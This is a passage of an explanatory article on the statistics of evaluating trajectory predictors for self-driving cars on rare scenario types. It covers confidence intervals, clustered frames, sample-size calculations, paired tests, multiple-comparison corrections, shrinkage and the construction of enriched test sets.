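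The rule comes mainly from medicine, where a drug trial may end without a single case of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, notes that the rule also works within a subgroup, such as an age group, with n as the number of patients in that subgroup. Similarly, a predictor with no failures in 25,000 test cases, of which 41 are cyclists swerving around a car door, could still fail on about 7% of such cyclists.

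The rule also gives the smallest test that could support a claim. Showing that a predictor's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases of the scenario type with no failures. If the type makes up 1% of the test set, that requires about 30,000 test cases, more than the roughly 25,000 in the Argoverse 2 test set. If the predictor fails even once, the test needs to be larger.

### Confidence intervals for an average error

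For a displacement error, the standard error of the average is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the error varies from case to case. The usual 95% interval is again the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Because of the square root, halving its width takes four times as many cases.

*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the common rule of thumb that 30 cases per group are enough for this formula. That may be reasonable for blood pressure, but forecast errors often include a few very large ones. Suppose a predictor's error on merging cars is around 1 metre in 98% of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. In the other 2%, it predicts that a car will stop, but the car drives on, and the error is 40 metres. Its true average error is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.78 metres.

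A sample of 30 cases has a 55% chance of containing none of the huge misses. In that case the average is about 1 metre, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 metres, which is narrow but excludes the true value. If the sample contains one huge miss, the average is 2.3 metres and s jumps to 7.1 metres, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 4.9 metres. This interval contains the true value but is too wide to be very useful. Someone reading a published result sees only one of these intervals, and the narrow one looks more trustworthy.

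Errors this uneven do occur. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found a 150-metre miss for MotionCNN, which would by itself add 3 metres to the average error of a scenario type with 50 cases. A single large error affects the miss rate less, because a 150-metre miss counts the same as a 10-metre one.

### What the bootstrap can and cannot repair

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without assuming a bell curve. For a scenario type with 30 cases, it works like this:

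1. Draw 30 cases at random from the 30, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the average error of the drawn cases.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

The bootstrap suits measures with no simple formula for the standard error, such as the ratio of two predictors' errors. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends at least 10,000 repetitions when accuracy matters.

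If several cases come from the same scene, the bootstrap should draw whole scenes. Interactions in one scene share traffic, weather and sensor faults, so drawing them separately would treat related cases as independent evidence. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, a study of whether interacting drivers change their speed at the same time or one after the other. In each of 2,000 repetitions, they drew scenes at random and kept every interaction in each drawn scene.

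The bootstrap can only reuse cases already in the sample. In the merging example, if the sample has no huge miss, none of the 10,000 resamples has one either, and the interval stays at about 0.9 to 1.1 metres. If the sample has one huge miss, about 36% of the resamples leave it out and others include it two or three times, so the interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.0 metres. This interval excludes the impossible negative values but is hardly more informative.

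The bootstrap fails completely for the worst error in a scenario type, because no resample can contain a larger error than the sample does. It also makes intervals for averages too narrow by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the size of each group that is resampled separately. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* mentions a British survey on welfare cheating that had only two people in each group, which made the standard error 29% too small. Splitting a test set into dozens of tiny scenario types and resampling within each one causes the same problem.

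Resampling whole scenes requires enough scenes, however many cases each one holds. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on tests of language models. One test had 100 school mathematics problems based on fewer templates, much as several cases can come from one scene. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On a test of 40 programming tasks, the intervals from resampling whole software projects contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one.

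### Why frames of one encounter are not separate cases

Many evaluations make a new forecast at every time step, so one encounter produces several scored frames. Hugenholtz and colleagues' mode-correct rates are percentages of such frames. The frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a predictor that gets the order of the cars wrong in one frame will probably get it wrong in the next.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much the frames of an encounter resemble each other. It is roughly the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between encounters. If frames from one encounter are no more alike than frames from different encounters, ρ is 0. If every frame in an encounter gives the same result, ρ is 1. With n frames in total and m per encounter, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would carry as much information,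 is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose each of the 41 pairs supplied 8 frames and ρ were 0.6. Both numbers are assumptions, since Hugenholtz and colleagues don't report a correlation and most of their pairs have only a few frames. There would be 328 frames, and

328 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 328 / 5.2 ≈ 63

so they would be worth about 63 independent cases.

Treating frames as independent can change the conclusion. The baseline's mode-correct rate is 6.6 percentage points higher than AgentFormer's. If each predictor's 328 frames are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 13 points. That just excludes zero, so a paper could call the baseline significantly better. With 63 effective cases, the interval is about −8 to 21 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

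Recording more frames of the same encounters would hardly help. With 80 frames per pair instead of 8, the effective sample size would rise from 63 to 68, and it could never exceed 41 / 0.6, which is also about 68. Recording 40 more encounters would nearly double the effective sample size.

Qiu's experiments test this formula by comparing its predictions with the spread of actual scores. Scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. In the 10-template tests, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. Qiu then estimated ρ at 0.74 from other questions and widened the intervals by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), after which they contained the true score 93% of the time. For the programming tasks, ρ was only about 0.04, so a value from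 one kind of test can be badly wrong for another. A team testing predictors would need to estimate ρ from its own recordings, perhaps using the results of earlier models.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommended, make a similar correction without a separate estimate of ρ. The calculation subtracts the overall average from each case's score, adds up these differences within each scene, and squares each scene's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by n. If the cases in a scene tend to fall on the same side of the average, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

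Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times as large as the ordinary one. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. However, clustered standard errors, like the scene bootstrap, need many groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals were also too narrow when the test was small.

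### How many cases it takes to tell two predictors apart

The calculations so far start from a finished test. The number of cases can also be worked out in advance, once the evaluator has decided which difference would matter. Suppose predictor A fails in 5% of the cases of some type and predictor B in 10%. The usual requirements are a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, each predictor needs

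n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 10%, the two terms in the brackets are 0.730 and 0.312, so

n = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.05² ≈ 435

*Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide for surgeons, uses the same rates in an example about patients who need a second operation on a broken ankle, and gets 433 because it rounds intermediate values.

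If the scenario type has a 1% test share, 435 cases of it require a test set of about 43,500. Smaller differences and rarer failures quickly become expensive:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Cases of the type, per predictor | Test cases at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 76 | 7,600 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 43,500 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,471 | 147,100 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 | 231,900 |

These counts treat the two predictors' results as unrelated. When both predictors run on the same cases, a paired comparison usually needs fewer.

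A scenario type that makes up 1% of the Argoverse 2 test set would have about 250 cases. By the same formula, 250 cases give a 56% chance of noticing that B fails twice as often as A, while 41 cases give a chance of about 13%. With 41 cases, B's failure rate would have to be around 27% for the chance to reach 80%.

The 435 cases must also be independent. With 8 frames per encounter and a correlation ρ of 0.6 between frames of the same encounter, each encounter counts as about 1.5 independent cases (8 / 5.2), so the comparison needs around 283 encounters, or 2,260 frames.

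Real datasets rarely have that many of the more dangerous interactions. Li and colleagues searched six collections of traffic recordings for conflicts between vehicles whose paths cross or converge from different directions. They counted only conflicts in which the vehicles reached the shared space within a second of each other and at least one noticeably changed speed.

| Dataset | Conflicts |
|---|---|
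| rounD | 906 |
| Waymo | 491 |
| INTERACTION | 436 |
| nuPlan | 316 |
| inD | 121 |
| highD | 0 |

Three of the six datasets reach 435 cases, one of them by a single case. These counts include recordings that would be needed for training, and they combine left turns with roundabout entries. HighD has no cases because it consists of motorway recordings.

For average errors, the corresponding formula is

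n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × s² / D²

where D is the difference to detect. If the error within a type has a standard deviation of 2 metres, detecting a difference of half a metre takes about 250 cases per predictor. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out that halving the difference quadruples the number of cases, so a quarter of a metre takes about 1,000. A few huge misses can make s much larger than a small pilot test suggests, and the true requirement grows with its square.

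### "We found no weakness" and "there is no weakness"

Suppose a developer tests a new predictor on 41 crossings, finds no significant difference from the old one, and reports that the new predictor has no weakness at crossings. The test had about a 13% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 5% to 10%, so it would probably have found no significant difference even if the new predictor failed twice as often.

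Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, explains that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence that an effect exists but never that it is absent. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found that some projects that repeat published experiments counted it as a success when neither the original study nor the repeat found an effect. Researchers can nearly always get that result by using small enough samples. A developer who would rather not find a weakness in a predictor can likewise test it on too few cases, and may do so unintentionally because rare scenario types have small samples anyway.

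Showing that a predictor has no important weakness requires deciding before the test what failure rate would count as important. If that limit is 5%, a confidence interval entirely above 5% shows a weakness, one entirely below it shows that any weakness is smaller than the limit, and one that contains 5% is inconclusive. By this standard, the results are inconclusive for AgentFormer, the constant-velocity baseline and even the oracle, which had no failures in 41 pairs. A predictor with no failures in 100 cases would pass, since its Wilson interval ends at 3.7%.

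Gadzhiev and Morochko measured how much a predictor's error grows when it receives fewer observations per second. They had predicted that the error would grow by more than 20% at one observation per second. It grew by 20.3%, with an interval of 18.4% to 22.3%. They called this result inconclusive, saying it neither confirmed their hypothesis nor showed that the observation rate has no effect.

They also decided in advance to draw no conclusions about any group with fewer than 300 test cases. The threshold is arbitrary, but it is a sensible minimum for moderately rare failures. With 15 failures in 300 cases, the Wilson interval around the 5% rate runs from about 3% to 8%. For failures that should happen less than once in a thousand cases, 300 is far too few.

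A large sample is not enough if the measure can't detect the failure. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. Testing the Social Force model on ten times as many cases would have made its result of zero predicted collisions more precise, but that measure would still have missed collisions between the model's predicted paths and other pedestrians' true paths.

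## Comparing models across many scenario types

Researchers normally run competing predictors on the same cases, so they can compare the errors case by case.

### Comparing two predictors case by case

Some cases are hard for every predictor. If a test set happens to contain many of them, both average errors rise together and the difference between them hardly changes. For two predictors with errors a and b on each case,

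variance of (a − b) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

The covariance is large when the predictors do poorly on the same cases. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains how to calculate the standard error of the average difference by subtracting one score from the other on every case, taking the standard deviation of these differences and dividing it by √n.

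If each predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres, an unpaired comparison needs about 250 cases per predictor to detect a half-metre difference in mean error. If the two predictors' errors on the same cases have a correlation of 0.8, the per-case differences have a standard deviation of 1.26 metres, and a paired comparison needs about 50 cases. If the errors are uncorrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of cases needed.

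How much pairing helps varies in practice. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested image classifiers on original and altered versions of the same pictures. Pairing reduced the variance of the measured change to about a third of its unpaired value for digital corruptions, but only to 87% on another collection of images. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, considered a language model and a compressed copy that are each right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing would make the uncertainty in their accuracy difference look about 2.2 times as large as it is. Two rival trajectory predictors probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so pairing would help less when comparing them.

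For failures, the standard paired method is McNemar's test, from 1947. Suppose predictors A and B run on the same 250 merging cases:

| | A succeeds | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| B succeeds | 218 | 4 |
| B fails | 14 | 14 |

A fails in 18 cases (7.2%) and B in 28 (11.2%). The test uses only the 18 cases on which they disagree, because the 232 with the same result for both can't show which is better. B alone fails in 14 of the 18, and A alone in 4. If the predictors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 3.1%. This p-value is below the usual 5% limit. An unpaired test on the same failure rates gives a p-value of 12%.

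McNemar's original formula approximates this calculation:

(14 − 4)² / (14 + 4) = 5.6

The corresponding p-value is 1.8%, which is too low. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge of MRI scanners, therefore uses the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

The exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements between two predictors. Even if all the disagreements favour the same predictor, five give a p-value of 6.3%, while six give 3.1%. In the 41 nuScenes pairs, AgentFormer had four last-moment failures and the baseline had one, so the two could have disagreed on at most five pairs, too few for the exact test to find a significant difference.

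When failures are rare, even a large test set can provide too little evidence to tell two models apart. In *MOVER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, one version of the system had 18 collisions and another had 29, out of 15,357 checks each. The first version had 38% fewer collisions, but the p-value for the difference is 0.14. The calculation also treated collisions as independent. Because one planned path can collide at several of the checked times, the real evidence is even weaker.

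### When another training run changes the ranking

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, but researchers usually want to show that one design is better than another. A number called the random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training cases, so training the same design with another seed gives a network with somewhat different errors.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared language models that differed only in their training seed. On one set of questions, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, while on another, fewer did. A significant difference between two networks can therefore be real but come mostly from their training seeds rather than their designs.

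Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, measured how much this matters for trajectory predictors. They first trained four models once each on the standard Argoverse 2 split. The models received 4.5 seconds of movement and forecast the next six, with six guesses:

| Model | minADE | Joint minADE | Joint minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.73 m | 1.75 m | 4.39 m | 0.119 |
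| FJMP | 0.77 m | 1.62 m | 3.73 m | 0.204 |
| AutoBot | 2.32 m | 3.21 m | 4.83 m | 0.417 |
| Wayformer | 0.83 m | 1.73 m | 3.87 m | 0.087 |

FJMP, which predicts road users jointly, has the lowest error on both joint metrics. Its joint minADE is 6% lower than that of Wayformer, which predicts road users one at a time, and its joint minFDE is 3% lower. A paper could easily have presented this result as evidence for joint prediction.

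Schumann and colleagues then used nine-fold cross-validation. They merged the training and test data, divided them at random into nine equal parts and trained each model nine times, each time with a new seed and a different part held back for testing. FJMP's joint errors varied so much between runs that it could come out either ahead of Wayformer or behind it, so the cross-validation did not confirm its apparent lead. AutoBot's results were the most spread out and Wayformer's the least. Schumann and colleagues show these spreads as box plots but don't test the differences for significance.

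The seed and the data split changed together between runs, so the spreads combine their effects. A run may score badly because of an unlucky seed, training data that lacked something useful, or hard test cases. Schumann and colleagues argue that the split can't be the only cause, since Wayformer faced the same random splitting and its scores hardly varied. That is reasonable, but AutoBot could be more sensitive to which cases it trains on. Separating the causes would require running several seeds on each split.

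*TrajFlow* (2023) varied only the random seed, training each model five times on the fixed nuScenes split. Trajectron++ had a minADE of 1.96 metres with a standard deviation of 0.02, or 1%. The standard deviation was 4% of the average error for MID and 9% for PECNet, which did very badly on this dataset. The models and data are different here, but the results show that a lead of a few per cent can be meaningful for one design and well within the noise for another.

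The same caution applies to other results in *STEP*. When AutoBot received 4.5 seconds of movement instead of 1.5, sampled four times a second, its minADE rose from 1.48 to 2.32 metres. Schumann and colleagues trained one network per setting, so some of this rise may be due to chance. In another experiment, on German roundabouts, FJMP had the highest final error of the four models but tied for the best AUC, 0.990, at predicting whether a driver would go first or yield. The lowest AUC was 0.974, and each model was again run only once, so these differences may also be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in final error between FJMP, at 5.78 metres, and Wayformer, at 2.98.

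Scores on rare scenario types probably vary more between runs than the overall average does. Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the variation in fairness scores to groups with few examples in the training data. The main cause was the order of the training examples. Changing that order for a single pass through the data could shift a group's accuracy while barely affecting overall performance. *STEP* doesn't break its spreads down by scenario type, so we can't tell from it whether the same holds for cyclists or U-turns.

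Averaging several runs of each design gives a fairer comparison than choosing the best run. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), an image classifier averaged 94.4% accuracy, and its luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. But after long training, the seeds that did well on one half of the test images did hardly better than average on the other half. *MOVER* has only one run per version for its nuScenes results, and warns readers not to interpret a 2.2-millimetre difference between two versions.

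### False alarms when there are many types

Suppose two predictors are equally good on each of 20 scenario types, and a developer tests every type at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The developer has a 64% chance of finding at least one weakness that doesn't exist. If the types overlap, this probability changes, but the expected number of false alarms is still 20 × 0.05 = 1.

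Adding models increases the number of tests quickly, because each pair of models is compared. *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering design, compares eight models, which makes 28 pairs. Testing each pair on 20 scenario types would take 560 tests. If all the models were equally good, about 28 of those tests would still show a significant difference at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. *MRI-Eval* does the equivalent for nine question categories by multiplying each p-value by nine. Holm's method is slightly less strict but also keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit.

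The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the types it flags, usually to 5%. It compares the p-value at rank k with k × 0.05/20, finds the last one that is within its limit, and flags that type and every type ranked before it. In this invented example, the 14 remaining types all have p-values above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
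|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0080 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Without correction, the models appear to differ on six scenario types. That number falls to one with Bonferroni, two with Holm (whose limit at rank 2 is 0.00263 before rounding) and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. The p-value at rank 3 is above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit, but that type still counts because the p-value at rank 5 is within its limit.

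Holm suits a published claim that one predictor is better than another on particular scenario types, because a single false claim would mislead buyers or regulators. It is valid however the tests are related. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a developer looking for types to investigate further, who can accept one wasted investigation in twenty. Its guarantee requires that the tests be independent or that their errors tend to go in the same direction.

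Every correction for multiple comparisons also makes real weaknesses harder to detect. If model A fails in 5% of cases and model B in 10%, a test with 250 unpaired cases per model has a 56% chance of detecting the difference. A Bonferroni correction for 20 scenario types reduces that chance to about 18%. Missing a weakness that could injure someone may be a worse error than raising a false alarm. Evaluators can limit this loss by naming a few critical types before the test, correcting only for those, and treating differences found in other types as tentative until checked on new recordings.

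On one measure in *CADEngBench*, 17 of the 28 pairs differ significantly after Holm's correction. None do on the hardest level, which has fewer comparable cases, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

### Why the worst type looks worse than it is

*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) points out that corrections for multiple comparisons change the threshold a difference must pass but not the estimate itself. The estimate for the worst scenario type also needs scrutiny, because a type can rank last by chance as well as because the model performs poorly on it.

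Suppose a predictor's true failure rate is 5% on each of 20 scenario types, and the test set has 50 cases of each. Each type will have 2.5 failures on average, but the type with the most failures will average 5.7, a failure rate of about 11%. There is also an 80% chance that at least one type will have no failures. Someone reporting these results would probably describe one type as a serious weakness and another as a perfect strength, although the predictor performs equally well on all of them. With 500 cases of each type, the highest observed failure rate falls to about 7% on average.

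Scenario types with few examples are the most likely to have extreme results, whether high or low. In *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) reanalysed death rates for 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named those with the highest and lowest rates. The rates varied more among small trusts than large ones, as chance alone would predict.

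Road engineers have the same problem when they choose sites for safety work based on high accident counts. Part of a high count is usually bad luck, so the count tends to fall the next year whatever the engineers do. FHWA's *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994) describes this as a common pitfall in judging whether the work helped. A developer who retrains a predictor to fix its worst scenario type can make the same mistake. In the example, the failure rate on fresh cases would fall from 11% to 5% even if the retraining had done nothing.

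Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of differences between groups have this upward bias. They tested the gap between the best and worst group, the largest deviation from the average, the variance across groups and three other measures on simulated data with 5 to 150 groups. All six overstated the true differences, and when the total number of cases was fixed, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A model's performance would therefore look more uneven on a test set divided into 40 scenario types than on the same set divided into 10.

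For the variance, the size of the bias is known:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

In the example with 20 equal types, each observed failure rate has a sampling variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / 50 = 0.00095. The observed rates will therefore have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, even though the true rates are identical. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed rates removes this bias.

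Bootstrap intervals need a second correction because resampling adds sampling noise to data that already contain it. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 cases with identical true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. The 95% bootstrap intervals never contained zero, even after the researchers subtracted the sampling variance once. When they subtracted roughly twice as much, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time. When the groups' true performance differed, the intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time without correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with both.

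The double correction changed a conclusion about a model that predicts, from real census data, whether people earn over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals for the variance between groups were above zero, which suggested that the model's ability to identify high earners differed by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero. The uncorrected intervals were not evidence of a difference, because they were almost guaranteed to be above zero. The uncorrected variance can reach zero only if every group has exactly the same score.

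### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

The true variance between types can also help produce a better estimate for each type. Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, combines a type's own result with the overall average:

pooled estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × overall average

w = t² / (t² + v)

Here t² is the true variance between types and v is the sampling variance of this type's result. If the true results barely differ between types, or if a type has few cases, w is small and the estimate stays close to the average. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses a 1979 version of this formula from survey statistics.

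Suppose a predictor's overall failure rate is 5% and the observed variance across types with 50 cases each is 0.00135. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.00095 leaves t² = 0.0004, a true standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The table shows the pooled estimates for a type with an observed failure rate of 12%, with v computed from the overall rate:

| Cases of the type | Weight on its own result | Pooled failure rate |
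|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 7.1% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 11.3% |

Road safety engineers use the same idea under the name empirical Bayes, and the US *Highway Safety Manual* includes it. In an example from *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a model of similar roads predicts 4 crashes a year on a one-mile stretch that had 12. Combining the two numbers gives an estimate of about 7.5.

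### When pooling hides a dangerous type

Pooling can also make a dangerous type look safe. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, found this on a US government website that compared hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. As a group, small hospitals had clearly higher death rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. But each had too few patients to show that it was dangerous, so the website's model pulled the small hospitals' estimates close to the national average of about 15%, and nearly all of them appeared average.

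Rare scenario types resemble the small hospitals, because a type with few test cases usually has few training cases too, so predictors may well do worse on it. Pulling its failure rate towards an average made up mostly of common types would then understate the danger.

One remedy is to pull each estimate towards similar cases instead of the overall average. When George and colleagues let the expected death rate depend on how many heart attacks a hospital treated, the estimates for small hospitals rose and the model predicted later deaths much better. They also recommend checking the estimates in aggregate. Suppose ten rare scenario types each have 20 new cases and a pooled failure rate of around 6%. Together they should produce about 12 failures. If they produce 30, the pooling is too strong, even though no single type has enough cases to show it.

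In results from Kawano and colleagues, the choice of what to pull estimates towards mattered more than pooling itself. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 kinds of task from about 27 questions each, then checked the estimates against its results on all 9,324 questions. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points without pooling, and pulling the estimates towards the overall average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the method also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which tasks belonged to the same benchmark. Evaluations of trajectory predictors could similarly use earlier predictors' failure rates and broader scenario categories such as "junctions".

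*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for evaluating models on groups that combine several attributes. When a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients was divided into 32 groups by sex, age and ethnicity, nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 people. The method uses regression to estimate a model's performance on each group from the effects of the separate attributes, plus an adjustment for their combination. A penalty on the size of these effects keeps them at zero unless the data support them. Applied to traffic, the method would estimate a predictor's failure rate for cyclists turning left partly from data on other cyclists and partly from data on other left turns.

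Herlihy and colleagues tested this on repeated samples from about 74,000 hospital admissions, using the full data as the truth. Structured regression and two simpler pooling methods were much more accurate than averaging each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression's 95% intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones. Pooling doesn't always give reliable intervals. In a simulation of school test results in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a standard pooled model's 95% intervals contained the true group average only 72% of the time.

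Structured regression can miss a failure that occurs only when certain conditions are combined. If a predictor handles cyclists and left turns well but fails on cyclists turning left, ten cases may be too few to overcome the penalty on interaction effects, and the estimate will make the predictor look safer than it is. More such cases would reveal the failure, but a test set that matches ordinary traffic will contain few of them.

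## Building test sets with enough rare cases

If cyclists swerving around a car door make up 0.1% of traffic cases, a random sample must contain about 435,000 cases to include 435 of them. Developers therefore search large archives for rare situations, reserve unusual behaviour for testing, or simulate it. These test sets don't resemble ordinary traffic, so a predictor's average error on them no longer estimates its error on the road.

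### Searching recordings

To build the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Ettinger and colleagues searched an archive at least tens of times larger than the dataset they published. They wrote conditions that a database can check, such as whether one car changed lanes or how many seconds apart two cars crossed the same point, and combined them into queries. The queries looked for nine kinds of interaction:

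- merges
- lane changes
- turns without a protecting signal
- left turns at intersections
- right turns at intersections
- vehicles meeting pedestrians
- vehicles meeting cyclists
- road users coming close together
- strong acceleration

The search produced about 104,000 clips of 20 seconds, with the interaction near the middle of each. Ettinger and colleagues used 70% for training, 15% for validation, and 15% for testing. In the interactive validation set, 77.5% of the scenes have two interacting vehicles, 14.9% have a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% have a vehicle and a cyclist. These percentages depend on the search queries, so they don't measure how common each type of interaction is on the road.

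Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, scored each road user for "interestingness". They started from recordings already tagged for interesting or difficult events. Sharp turns, hard braking, complicated lanes, crowded surroundings and paths that cross the recording car's route all raised the score, as did belonging to a rare class such as motorcyclists. They cut 11-second scenarios from each 30-second recording and chose the road user with the highest score as the main one to predict. This gave 250,000 scenarios, 25,000 of them in the test set.

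Even so, some classes remained rare. In results for an early version of the dataset, Wilson and colleagues list 9,955 cases, of which 87 are cyclists and 39 are motorcyclists. A simple predictor missed 61% of the motorcyclists and 70% of the cars, but the 95% confidence interval for the motorcyclists (Wilson score method) runs from 46% to 75%, so these results don't show whether motorcyclists are easier or harder to predict than cars. How often a class appears also depends on location and season, since motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in wintertime Detroit.

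Waymo's 2025 dataset, WOD-E2E, is for systems that plan the car's own path directly from camera images, but its construction shows how much searching the rarest events require. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched for these events using hand-written rules and an AI model that can interpret images. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected 70% of what it had found, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving.

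The finished dataset has 4,021 segments, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Xu and colleagues sorted the segments into 11 categories, such as construction zones, debris on the road, and vehicles cutting in. The test set averages 137 segments per category, and a system with no failures in 137 cases could still have a true failure rate of about 2%. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on driving in rare situations, uses the same split and adds its own labels.

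The reviewers checked only what the search had found, so the trial measured how often the search picked out ordinary driving by mistake, but not how often it missed a rare event. The other 6.38 million miles may contain many events that none of the rules describe.

Waymo's queries also use the part of the recording that the predictor has to forecast. Like other tests with labels based on the true future, a test built with them is poor at revealing false alarms, such as a predicted lane change that never happens.

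### Holding out unusual behaviour

Another approach changes which existing recordings go into the test set. It suits gap acceptance, where a driver without the right of way decides whether to go before or after an approaching car. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) puts the smallest accepted gaps and the largest rejected gaps into the test set, a method it calls a critical split. The large rejected gaps are mostly just surprising, but the small accepted gaps are dangerous because the approaching car may have to brake.

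The training data contain no examples this extreme, so the test measures how well a predictor extrapolates. A company would normally train its final predictor on all its recordings, including the unusual ones, so the critical split probably underestimates how well that predictor would do on similar cases.

The split can also penalize a predictor for being right about most drivers. If 5% of drivers take a three-second gap, a predictor that gives each driver a 5% chance of taking it is right. But if the test set contains only the drivers who took the gap, the outcome it rates most likely is wrong every time. Real predictors also receive speeds and positions, which may help them recognize an unusual driver, but some of these decisions are probably unpredictable.

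Schumann and colleagues used the critical split and ten random splits to compare versions of a model that simulates human decision-making. In some versions, the car with the right of way reacted to the other driver, and in others it kept a constant speed. On the random splits, the reacting versions were significantly better in 7% of 88 comparisons and significantly worse in 2%. On the critical split, they were better in 7% and worse in 22%.

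About 4 of 88 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so the random splits hardly favour either design. The critical split gives better evidence for the constant-speed versions, but there was only one such split, and many of its comparisons share the same data.

In *Smooth-Trajectron++*, Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov (2023) used a critical split of motorway lane changes to test five variants of Trajectron++ that shift attention between neighbouring vehicles more gradually. When the forecast was made as a gap first opened, most variants did worse than the original at predicting whether the driver would take it. When it was made later, once the gap had reached a fixed size, four of the five did better. So even on a fixed set of unusual cases, the result can depend on when the predictor makes its forecast.

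### Reweighting an enriched test set

An enriched test set can still give an estimate of the average error on the road if the road share of each scenario type is known. The calculation replaces test shares with road shares:

road error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

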